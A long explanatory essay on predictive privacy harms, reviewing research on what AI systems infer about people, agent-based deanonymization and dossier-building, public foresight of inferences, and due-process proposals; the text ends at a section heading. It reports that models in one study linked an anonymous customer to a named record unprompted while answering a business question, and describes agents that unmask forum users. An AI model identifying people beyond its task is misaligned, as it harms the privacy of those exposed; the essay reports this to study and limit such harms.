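Mark Bun, one of the ten people who signed the 2021 letter, has since tried with other researchers to measure one kind of predictive harm. They start from the principle that taking part in a study shouldn't, by itself, materially change how anyone treats the participant. Nobody can observe the same person both taking part and staying out, so they compare two groups.

Suppose a dataset is split at random into halves, and a procedure releases data from only one of them. Someone then uses the release to build a predictor, which gives each person a score between −1 and 1 for how confidently it assigns them some trait. Because the split was random, the two halves should get similar scores. If they don't, the predictor has picked up something about the particular people in the release. The procedure is "demographically coherent" if the gap between the two sets of scores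 reaches a limit α with probability at most β.

They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance scores must move to turn one set into the other. In an invented example, 80% of people with a cognitive disability in the released half score 0.9 and 20% score 0.1. In the other half, 30% score 0.9 and 70% score 0.1. To make the two sets match, half of the scores must move by 0.8, so the distance is 0.4. If the limit is 0.1, the release fails.

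A government could easily cause such a gap by accident. Bun and colleagues consider a data release meant to help disability research, in which officials remove names and locations but keep cognitive-disability status. When they modelled it with a real dataset and an ordinary learning method, the resulting predictor was substantially more likely to label people with a cognitive disability as disabled if their records were in the release. An employer who used the predictor could therefore discriminate against them for having taken part, without intending to attack anyone's privacy. The comparison can be made separately for each vulnerable group, so a good average doesn't hide the harm, and it doesn't require knowing whether the predictions are true.

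Because an office can't know which traits people will try to predict from its data, or how, Bun and colleagues also define a stricter condition, under which no learning method applied to a release may produce incoherent predictions. They prove that every differentially private release satisfies this condition to a degree that depends on ε, and that some releases without differential privacy satisfy it too. The first result could help officials choose an ε based on how large a gap in treatment they are willing to risk.

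Bun and colleagues sometimes use the phrase "predictive privacy harms" for what they measure, but they mean something narrower than Crawford and Schultz do. The smoking study would pass their test, since a predictor that gives every smoker a 15% risk does so in both halves. The invented shop's pattern would also pass. If the shop split its 10,000 customers at random, it would flag about 207 in each half, of whom about 60 would be pregnant. The scores would match almost perfectly, but the shop would still have guessed the pregnancies of about 120 women. Bun and colleagues present coherence as one necessary condition among several, so missing this harm is a limit of their aim rather than a mistake.

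### The theorem that Crawford and Schultz cite

Crawford and Schultz rest part of their case on a result about differential privacy from Chaudhuri and Hsu's *Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning* (2011). Crawford and Schultz write that "in many contexts, it is impossible to guarantee differential privacy" when a learning algorithm draws data from a continuous distribution. They take this to mean that nobody can know in advance exactly when such an algorithm will predict personally identifiable information, and so nobody can predict where protection will be needed.

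Chaudhuri and Hsu studied how many examples an algorithm needs to learn a rule for sorting people into two classes while satisfying differential privacy. They proved that when the data can take any value on a continuous scale and there are infinitely many possible rules, any private algorithm with a finite number of examples fails to learn an accurate rule for at least some distributions of the data.

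Suppose each shop in a country wants to learn a cutoff, the amount of spending on vitamins above which a customer is probably pregnant. Without a privacy requirement, a shop can choose any cutoff that separates its pregnant customers from the rest. Suppose instead that a private method has to work for K different shops, whose customers cluster so tightly around K different cutoffs that no single cutoff is accurate for more than one shop.

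Suppose a differentially private method, with ε at 0.1, estimates a shop's cutoff from 100 of its records. Replacing all 100 with another shop's records changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. If the method finds the second shop's cutoff at least half the time from that shop's own records, it must also produce that cutoff from the first shop's records with a probability of at least about 1 in 44,000. The same is true for every other shop with a different cutoff. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the method can work for at most about 44,000 shops with different cutoffs. A continuous scale has infinitely many possible cutoffs, so no finite number of records is enough for all of them.

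Crawford and Schultz misdescribe this result. Chaudhuri and Hsu show that no algorithm can be both private and accurate for every possible distribution. An algorithm can always satisfy differential privacy alone, for example by ignoring its data and answering at random. Chaudhuri and Hsu also describe two ways around the problem. A developer can use prior knowledge of what the data look like, as long as it doesn't come from the sensitive records, or can protect only the labels. Earlier research had shown that private learning is possible for any distribution when the data come in discrete steps. Tills record whole cents, so a range up to $100 has only 10,000 cutoffs, and the counting argument doesn't rule out learning one privately from 100 records.

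Even an accurate summary of the theorem wouldn't support their conclusion, because differential privacy has no bearing on when an algorithm will predict something personal. The study of smokers satisfied differential privacy and still led to a prediction about Alice. A program that prints a named participant's diagnosis violates differential privacy, yet everybody can see in advance what it will reveal.

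Crawford and Schultz could have made a stronger case with Dwork's impossibility proof. It shows that publishers of useful statistics can't guarantee that readers will learn nothing new about individuals, because publishers can't control what readers already know. This supports Crawford and Schultz's distrust of guarantees made when data is collected. But it doesn't show that later inferences about individuals are unforeseeable, since researchers who publish a 15% risk for smokers can expect insurers to read it.

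## What current AI systems can infer, and how reliable the inferences are

Researchers have measured how much a company or a stranger can find out in practice, which Dwork's proof does not quantify. The amount has grown quickly. In 2013 researchers needed tens of thousands of volunteers to build formulas that predicted a fixed list of traits. By December 2026 a general AI system could write a long dossier on a named person for about $100. The evidence is far stronger for some kinds of inference than for others.

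### Facebook likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their profiles through a Facebook app. The volunteers had an average of 170 "Likes" each, which were public clicks of approval on pages about things like bands or brands. The researchers condensed the table of users and Likes into at most 100 underlying patterns. For each trait, they fitted a formula on nine-tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone.

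Given one randomly chosen user from each of two groups, the formulas correctly identified which was which 95% of the time for African American and white users, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Being right about 88% of such pairs is much easier than being right about 88% of men. In the sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay, based on their profile entries. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the formula flags men who score above a cutoff that 5% of straight men exceed. Among 10,000 men, it would flag about 218 of the 430 gay men and 479 of the others, so only about 31% of the flagged men would be gay. This is close to the 29% in the invented shop, for the same reason.

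Few of the useful signals were obvious. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the formula combined weak hints from popular pages such as Britney Spears's. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Avoiding obviously revealing pages would therefore have done little to protect a user.

### Guessing a city from two words

Kosinski and colleagues had to collect the correct answers for each trait before they could predict it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could infer traits without that step. In one example, someone commented that they always get stuck at a nasty intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne.

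A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand side of the road, which Melbourne uses to keep waiting cars off its tram tracks. Developers trained GPT-4 to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers when it predicted badly, and did not train it to locate commuters. But linking hook turns to Melbourne and trams improves a model's predictions, and the same link lets it infer that a commuter who mentions a hook turn probably drives in Melbourne. The link came from texts such as travel guides and driving advice, whose authors disclosed nothing about that commuter.

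Such a phrase can be much stronger evidence than a basket of vitamins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 10 million users, 100,000 of whom live in Melbourne, and that 100 of the Melbourne users and ten of the others complain about hook turns on their commute. A user who makes the complaint then has a 100 in 110 chance, about 91%, of living in Melbourne.

Target had to decide to predict pregnancies before anyone built its model. With a language model, the user chooses which fact to infer, possibly years after training, and can choose a different one a minute later. The developer can't list all the questions in advance. This supports Crawford and Schultz's claim about processing better than the theorem they cited does.

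Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, income and location. They kept the 1,066 answers of which they were at least quite certain. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of these, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%), well on location (86.2%) and worst on income (62.5%). Staab and colleagues estimated that the model cost 1/100 as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

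No Reddit user confirmed any of the answers, so these figures measure how often the model agreed with careful human readers. If the same stereotype misled both, the test would have counted their mistake as a correct answer. The researchers could also fill in only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible answers (520 people times eight attributes). GPT-4's accuracy therefore applies only to details that human readers could infer from people's posts, and it doesn't show that a model can work out the income of a typical Reddit user.

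Even after Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove details such as names and places from the comments, GPT-4 got about 55% of locations right. They also built a chatbot that steered a friendly conversation towards the user's age, sex and home. It got 59% of these right, but its users were other copies of GPT-4 playing invented people, so the result is weak evidence about real conversations.

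### Putting a name to an account

An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task by itself, can search the web for someone who matches a writer's city, age and job. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and handles and asked an agent to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

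In a larger test, a system received a LinkedIn profile and had to find the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, and recall is the share of the people it could have found that it did find. Across their experiments, Lermen and colleagues achieved up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with near-zero recall for the best older method. In the LinkedIn test, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with all 89,000, where the older method had a recall of 0.1%.

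People who share little are much harder to identify. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across two sets of comments using only what they said about films, they correctly matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision.

The people in the Hacker News tests had openly linked their accounts, so they were probably less careful than people trying to stay anonymous. Each of them also had a matching account to find, which wouldn't always be true in practice. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method would still identify 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision. The evidence for this estimate is thin, because that precision requires the system to wrongly name no more than about one in a million people without a match, and the researchers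 tested it on only about 5,000 such people. Even zero errors in 5,000 people can't rule out an error rate of six in 10,000, at which nearly all the names would be wrong.

Lermen and colleagues also tested more realistic material, a set of interviews in which scientists describe how they use AI. The AI company Anthropic published the interviews in December 2025 after removing some identifying details. Within weeks, the computer scientist Tianshi Li had named six of the scientists. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 and named nine, though they had to judge the matches themselves, and two further names looked wrong. In this case, at least, Anthropic could have run such a test before publishing, and Lermen and colleagues recommend that researchers do so.

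They also say that their system uses the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. But identifying people from those clues now costs less, and people who write under a pseudonym have long relied on not being worth an investigator's time.

### Identifying people without being asked

In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of nearly half a million customers without their names, and two researchers later matched some of the customers to public reviews on the film site IMDb. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset to test AI agents in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave the agents a few of one customer's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and asked them to find that customer's record among 1,000.

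When given only two film ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% or 60.2% for the older method, depending on its settings, and 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. So for structured data such as film ratings, AI agents mostly save people the work of designing a method. Their advantage is larger for free text, which the older methods could hardly use.

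Another experiment by Ko and colleagues bears more directly on whether anyone can foresee these inferences. They made up pairs of small tables, one with names removed, and put exactly one person in both. They then asked the models an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Without being asked to identify anyone, Claude 4.5 connected the shared person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%.

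Each table had only ten rows, which makes a match far easier than in a real customer file, and there were 20 cases for each type of clue. Still, an analyst who wants to know about spending could end up seeing a customer's name, which neither of them would have expected. The developer could have foreseen it, because Ko and colleagues measured how often it happens and then reduced it. On these ordinary questions, an instruction to protect privacy cut the rate at which Claude identified a customer from 77% to 7%, and lowered its task score only from 0.97 to 0.92.

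### Newer models and fuller dossiers

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models released up to the summer of 2026 on 822 generated interviews, with names left out, based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best set-ups named 47% to 48% of the people. When the six strongest reported high confidence, 89% to 97% of their answers were right, so someone trying to identify people could discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only the confident ones. Three models named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using what they had learned in training.

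These people had sought publicity, and Wen and Li warn against treating the results as an estimate for the whole population. They also examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, which covers other professions as well as scientists, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is probably a better guide to the risk for an ordinary person who talks about work for a few minutes, though it leaves out any matches they couldn't verify.

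Better editing can also make people harder to identify. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports tests on 53 real interviews that researchers already knew to be vulnerable. After software blanked out names and similar details, AI agents still identified 26 to 40 of the people. After an AI system rewrote the revealing passages, the agents identified zero to seven, and the text kept 72% to 76% of its useful information.

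AI systems may be able to identify some people from their writing even when it reveals no facts about them. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from text she had never published. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), passages of 150 words were enough, but the model couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names. In *claude knows who you are*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a user who tried the same thing reported four successes and four failures. He thought the model had recognised his usual topics more than his style.

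The broadest test so far is *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, published on December 1, 2026. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that compiles a dossier on a named person from public online sources. It matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, at an eighteenth of the cost. About 140 people agreed to be investigated and 89 read their dossiers, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). They rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

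The agent worked out from the dates of two relationships that one participant had been unfaithful. It also found a home address that another participant thought was not "recorded anywhere on the internet". The participants knew the truth about themselves, so their ratings are better evidence than the 2023 results for Reddit users. But each rating is only an overall impression. The average dossier was 12,800 words long, so even a very accurate one could contain dozens of false statements.

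### "Everything from everything"

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Severin Engelmann and Helen Nissenbaum (2025) reject the conclusion some people draw from results like these, that AI can infer "everything from everything". Many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive categories such as health or religion. If AI could do this, the categories would be useless, because a company could infer the same facts from harmless-looking data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call abandoning the categories on these grounds "privacy nihilism". They argue that many of the most striking claims about AI come from bad science.

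Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complicated idea, such as depression, to fit data that represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it. One of their examples is a 2017 study in which Andrew Reece and Christopher Danforth looked for signs of depression in Instagram photographs. Engelmann and Nissenbaum see this fault at three stages of building such models.

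1. Researchers collect whatever data are easy to get. Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because that is where the light is. Social media photographs are plentiful, but no theory of depression makes their colours central to the illness.
2. Researchers then need right answers to train on, and they take those from a convenient source too. Reece and Danforth paid online workers to fill in a standard questionnaire and classified them as depressed or healthy from the results. Doctors use such questionnaires alongside interviews, examinations and medical history.
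3. Finally, they present a score as proof. The software found that colours differed between the two groups, but its accuracy measures how well it reproduces the questionnaire result. If that result is wrong about someone, the software scores a point for repeating the error.

In their defence, Reece and Danforth proposed their method for early screening, which doesn't need to be as accurate as a diagnosis. Results from a validated questionnaire are also meaningful, and photographs that predict them could help a doctor decide whom to ask about depression.

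Engelmann and Nissenbaum are more critical of chains of inference, which they call "proxy hopping". In one study, researchers used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, and then used the movement to infer an emotion. Errors can accumulate across the steps. If the first step is right 90% of the time and the second 70%, both are right about 63% of the time, assuming the errors are unrelated.

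In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that software could tell a gay man from a straight man in 81% of pairs of photographs from a dating site, and suggested that facial structure was part of the reason. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied that the software could have picked up glasses, beards and camera angle, which reflect how people present themselves. This was a strong case against the facial-structure explanation, but the guesses could still be right even if they were based on glasses, and they could be checked against whom the men had said on the site they wanted to meet.

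Engelmann and Nissenbaum's argument is weaker when they ask researchers to explain why their data are relevant to what they infer, because a prediction can be accurate without an explanation. For example, liking curly fries predicts high scores on intelligence tests, though nobody knows why. An explanation does help researchers tell when a pattern will stop working, as happened with Google Flu Trends, and it is essential when they have no independent way to check the inference.

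The guess about Melbourne and most of the 2026 identifications don't suffer from conceptual overfitting. An agent that names a scientist can point to a paper on the same project, and a human reader can follow the reasoning. Engelmann and Nissenbaum grant that AI's inferences pose "unprecedented challenges" to privacy law. They would keep the categories of data but stop relying on them alone. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the type of data and also on whom it is about, who sends and receives it, and on what terms. For example, a patient's symptoms may properly go to her doctor in confidence but not to an advertiser.

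### Facts that can be checked and traits that can't

The strength of the evidence depends largely on what researchers can compare a prediction with.

| What the system inferred | Study | What researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns a Hacker News account | Lermen and colleagues | The owner's own link to LinkedIn | 67% found; 90% of the names right |
| Where a Reddit user lives | Staab and colleagues | The researchers' reading of the same comments | 86% agreement |
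| Openness to new experience | Kosinski and colleagues | A personality questionnaire | Correlation of 0.43 |
| Depression, from the colours of photographs | Reece and Danforth | A questionnaire that online workers filled in | Disputed |

Someone's name, home or employer is a matter of record, so inferences about them can be checked. There is now strong evidence that AI systems can often infer such facts about people who have written a lot online, especially if the system may decline to answer when it is unsure. Inferences about pregnancy can also be checked, because a shop can see who later buys diapers.

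Personality is harder to infer. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means the formula would correctly identify the more open of two random users about 64% of the time. Kosinski and colleagues point out that this is nearly as good as the questionnaire itself, but the questionnaire is not very consistent, since its results from two sittings correlate at only 0.50. Later research has not found much stronger correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of many studies that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between social media traces and the five main personality traits, which means correctly ranking 59% to 63% of pairs. Honesty is harder still, because researchers can't test a dishonesty score without knowing who lied.

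Weak predictions still injure people because they can be worth using. Suppose an employer uses software to predict a trait in 10,000 applicants and rejects the half with the lowest predicted scores. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with scores on a proper questionnaire, the employer rejects about 2,000 of the 5,000 applicants who would have scored in the top half on the questionnaire. Rejecting half the applicants at random would have excluded about 2,500 of them, so the employer gains a little and has reason to keep the software.

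A system that is usually right can still harm people through its errors. In Wen and Li's tests, when the search results included the right person but the model failed to identify them, it named a specific other person 81.6% of the time. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that predicting a trait such as sexual orientation could threaten a person's freedom or life, even if the prediction was wrong.

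False predictions about traits are also harder to dispute. A man can use a utility bill to show that software has placed him in the wrong city, but if it labels him unreliable, no document will prove otherwise, and he may only be able to offer another questionnaire.

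## Whether people can foresee what will be inferred about them

Notice and choice works only if people can tell roughly what a company will learn from the data they hand over. Several recent studies have tested whether they can, and a few others have looked at how well developers foresee the harms their systems might cause.

### Guessing what a model can guess

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults four short online comments each. A language model could reliably infer exactly one of eight attributes from each comment: age, sex, place of birth, location, education, income, occupation or relationship status. The researchers didn't tell participants that there was only one. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The top two ratings counted as a yes and the bottom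 two as a no.

The researchers calculated two scores. The simple one is the share of the four inferable attributes to which a participant said yes. The weighted one also gives credit for ruling out the wrong attributes. For each comment, it is

½ × (h + c ÷ 7)

Here h is 1 if the participant said yes to the inferable attribute and 0 if not, and c is the number of the other seven attributes they correctly ruled out. A participant who says yes to the inferable attribute and correctly rules out three others scores ½ × (1 + 3/7), or about 0.71.

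Participants averaged 0.48 on the simple score and 0.58 on the weighted one, compared with 0.40 on both for random ratings. The weighted result is not much better than the 0.5 a participant would get by answering "unlikely" to everything. The averages imply that people noticed 48% of the attributes a model could infer and correctly ruled out about 68% of those it couldn't. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Some 8% of participants got all four attributes, and 14% missed all four. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

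Participants then learned the answer and tried to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. They succeeded 28% of the time. One comment came from a taxi driver who wrote that people respected him "driving them around more". A participant changed this to people taking him more seriously "when I gave them rides", which still reveals his job. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, given the same instructions, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded at best 24% of the time.

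To protect herself outside a study, a person has to notice the risk and then remove it. If the two abilities are unrelated, the chance of doing both is about 13% (48% × 28%).

The comments came from a collection of computer-generated posts by invented people, which limits what the results show. Some of the supposed clues are odd. For example, "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" is meant to reveal that the writer is single. A participant who missed that clue had failed to predict a stereotype, though the stereotype still affects a real user whom a chatbot takes for single. Participants also had no personal stake in the comments, so they may have tried less hard than they would with their own. However, they knew that something could be inferred and were looking for it, unlike people chatting normally.

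### Inferences from people's own phones

For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called PRIVA-SEE, which 465 US participants ran on their own phones. The app sent contacts, calendar entries, current location and at most ten photos to language models. It prioritised photos that were likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private". It returned five inferences about each person in under three minutes, on average.

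Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. They were well placed to judge facts about their own lives, but about a quarter of the inferences used a hedge such as "you or someone close to you", which makes them easier to get right. Some also required little inference. For example, the app used notes about an ADHD drug and a calendar entry titled "Happy 2 Months on Concerta" to infer that one participant was taking medication for ADHD.

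Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that data brokers averaged 24.4% accuracy when guessing people's gender and age group. The comparison is loose because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, while PRIVA-SEE chose the inferences that seemed most likely to be accurate, specific and sensitive. But the researchers had little computing power and used freely available models, so a large company could probably do better.

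Participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to each kind of data, before and after using the app. The researchers didn't ask them to predict the inferences beforehand, but if participants had already expected them, seeing them should have made little difference. Instead, comfort fell for all four kinds of data. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a typical participant would choose a higher comfort rating fell by about two-thirds for photos and about two-fifths for contacts, which people were already reluctant to share. About 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they wouldn't.

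These are intentions, which people who have just finished a privacy study may exaggerate. The study also had no comparison group that used the app without seeing any inferences, so part of the drop may come from having thought about privacy for half an hour. Still, the size of the change for photos suggests that many people had thought of a photo as a picture, without considering what software could infer from it.

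Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant, whose income the app had overestimated, worried about what the tax authorities or a burglar would conclude from the mistake. Even someone who knows exactly what her data reveals can't easily foresee an error like that.

### Which harms people expect and which inferences they accept

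People seem to foresee harms better when they are told what a system will infer and why. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (*What's Privacy Good for?*, 2025) asked 400 students about AI that infers personal data to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose job candidates. The students rated whether this would lead to 14 harms, including stereotyping, manipulation and harassment, for six types of data.

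Participants expected almost all the harms when the system used demographic data, emotional states or disabilities. They expected harm from inferences about motivation and problem-solving in education but not in hiring. They mostly disagreed that data such as personality traits were inherently private, yet expected that an AI using such data would stereotype people and make biased decisions. A law that protects only data people consider private would therefore fail to cover some harms they expect.

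This is weaker evidence of foresight than it may appear. The questionnaire named each harm, so the students only had to agree or disagree. Their answers to the 14 items were also so closely correlated that Gajavalli and colleagues treat them as a single measure of what they call privacy harm. Students who distrusted these systems may have agreed with most of the list without foreseeing 14 separate injuries. The study also did not check whether any of the harms happened.

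In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked which inferences people mind. They had 18 regular ChatGPT users rate 215 inferences that a model drew from the users' past conversations. Most users were more curious than upset, and average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Users were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. The 23 inferences that users found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. One woman, who saw an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and intensive coursework, said she "wasn't expecting to see this" and was startled by how much she had shared with OpenAI. Fifteen users asked how the system could have known.

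Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the company running the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on a user's behalf. Eighteen people, most of them daily chatbot users, can't represent the public, but the gap is wide. Being happy for a chatbot to guess your income doesn't mean accepting that an advertiser may have the guess.

### Whether developers do better

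A company could make up for its customers' poor foresight if it could foresee the inferences itself. Target's marketers knew what they were going to predict, but developers of general-purpose systems often don't.

In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required researchers to include a statement of their work's possible good and bad consequences. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of these and found that privacy was among the subjects researchers raised. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) extended the analysis to all 1,898 statements. Both studies describe what researchers wrote, but they came too soon after the conference to check the warnings against what happened later.

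Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. Many developers had left the template's request for risk information in place. The researchers then roughly compared the risks developers did mention with risks described in academic and industry frameworks and with harms in the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports.

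| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' list | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues call privacy and security a "distinct blind spot" for developers. The risks developers did raise in this area concerned code vulnerabilities, the sharing of copyrighted material without permission and models memorising their training data, none of which involves inferring something new about a stranger.

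The figures don't measure how often developers' predictions come true, because the incidents didn't come from the same models as the cards. Developers may also foresee a risk and not write it down. News reports are also an uneven record of harm, and they probably cover predictive privacy harms poorly, since a woman who never sees a job advert has nothing to tell a reporter. The 8% could therefore be too low.

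Prompting may help people identify privacy risks. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Privy*, tested a tool that takes developers through a privacy impact assessment. They asked 24 practitioners who weren't privacy experts to name three privacy risks in an invented product, either a meeting assistant or a feature that lets people choose who sees a social media post. Half used a worksheet, and half used a version in which a language model also suggested risks. Privacy experts, who didn't know which version had produced which report, rated the relevance of each risk on a six-point scale. Risks from the worksheet group averaged 4.06, and those from the language-model group averaged 5.09.

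One practitioner realised that the social media feature could infer users' personality from how they interact with posts, which is the kind of inference that Crawford and Schultz had in mind. So people who build systems can foresee such inferences when prompted to look for them. But every group had a list of twelve types of privacy risk, so the experiment can't show how much practitioners would have foreseen unaided. Interviews from an earlier stage of the project suggest that it might not have been much. One interviewee reported being aware of privacy risks only as a matter of complying with the law.

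The experts' ratings are also opinions about plausible harms to users of products that didn't exist, so nobody could check whether the harms occurred or whether the reports had missed a worse one. Some other tools described in *RiskLens* (2026) start from real events. Farsight, for example, finds reports of past incidents that resemble what a developer is building. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating known mistakes, but it will rarely turn up a kind of inference that nobody has yet reported.

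### What consent to collection covers

Consent normally extends only to what a person understands she is agreeing to. A woman who lets an app read her calendar has agreed to let it see her appointments. By that standard, she has agreed to an inference about her health only if she realised that the appointments could reveal it, and the studies suggest that people often wouldn't.

Sometimes a company plans to make an inference that the user doesn't know about. For example, it intends to look for signs of illness in her calendar, but its notice mentions only "calendar access". Her consent is defective because the company left something out, and an honest notice could fix that. In other cases neither side has thought of the inference, perhaps because the model that will make it doesn't exist yet or the company hasn't bought the second dataset that will make her appointments informative. The company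 then can't disclose the inference, so she can't accept or refuse it.

People can reasonably consent to uses they can't specify if they have a fair idea of the range of possible uses and trust somebody to enforce it. Volunteers, for example, give blood samples for future medical research that nobody has designed. A privacy notice saying that a company "may infer other information about you" sets no such limit. Wang and colleagues' participants missed about half of the inferable attributes with only eight to choose from, so people who accept such a notice are unlikely to understand its range.

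### Whether better warnings would help

Radway and colleagues think permission warnings could be much better. Android's standard permission request names the data an app wants without giving a reason. Apple makes developers give a reason, but developers tend to describe only the benefits. The researchers want both companies to require developers to state the privacy consequences too, for example that an app with access to a user's location can probably work out where she lives and works. They also suggest letting users preview the inferences before they grant access, ideally without the data leaving the phone.

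The study's own results are the best evidence for this proposal, since people became much less willing to share after seeing what the app had inferred. But the participants saw conclusions about their own lives, after they had sent the data. A standard sentence in a pop-up may have much less effect, and the study didn't test one. A preview would be closer to what participants saw, but it would show only what one model infers today from one phone, not what a company might conclude next year with a newer model and a data broker's records.

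Even an exact warning may not enable people to prevent an inference. Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute a comment revealed, and 72% of the rewrites still failed to hide it. They conclude that privacy protection "cannot depend on user vigilance". Software that suggests safer wording would help some people, though ChatGPT's rewrites failed half the time with a simple prompt.

Warnings can also deter people too much. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about people who get a numerical warning before posting. The number is an estimate of how many others share the details in the post. For instance, about 170 million people are women in the United States, but only about 11 million of them play tennis. Participants then wrote what would happen next. In 79 of the 132 stories, the character escaped being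 identified. Some participants imagined characters becoming anxious or censoring themselves, and many thought people would need advice on what to change. Because the stories were about fictional people, they are better evidence that users can understand such a warning than of what users would do. Still, many people go to Reddit for help with an illness or a bad relationship, and a frightening number could put them off asking.

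Monteiro and colleagues found that people were more comfortable with an intrusive inference when it didn't surprise them. A warning could therefore make users feel better about an inference without making it any less likely or harmful. Users who do object may have no practical way to refuse, because, as Gajavalli and colleagues point out, people often have to use services that require their data. Students at a university that predicts dropouts and job applicants screened by AI are in this position.

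Better warnings would still be useful when a company already knows what it plans to infer and the user can refuse, but they don't help people who never see them. In one case, PRIVA-SEE inferred a pregnancy from an ultrasound appointment in a participant's calendar, listed under another person's name. The participant confirmed that the pregnancy was a sister-in-law's. Even a clear warning in the app would have been shown to the participant rather than to her.

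## Giving people a hearing after a prediction is made

If neither a company nor its customers can list in advance what the company will infer, a law could apply once the company uses an inference to judge someone. Crawford and Schultz propose this approach, which they call procedural data due process. They would regulate how fairly a company treats a person when it uses big data to assign her an attribute or a category, rather than which data it collects or combines. Their examples include a health insurer that refuses coverage because it predicts a disease, and an employer that predicts how honest its job applicants are.

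The idea comes from the US Constitution, which forbids governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". That rule does not bind private insurers or shops, so the proposal applies it to them by analogy, and lawmakers would have to pass a statute to make it binding.

### Goldberg, Mathews and Friendly

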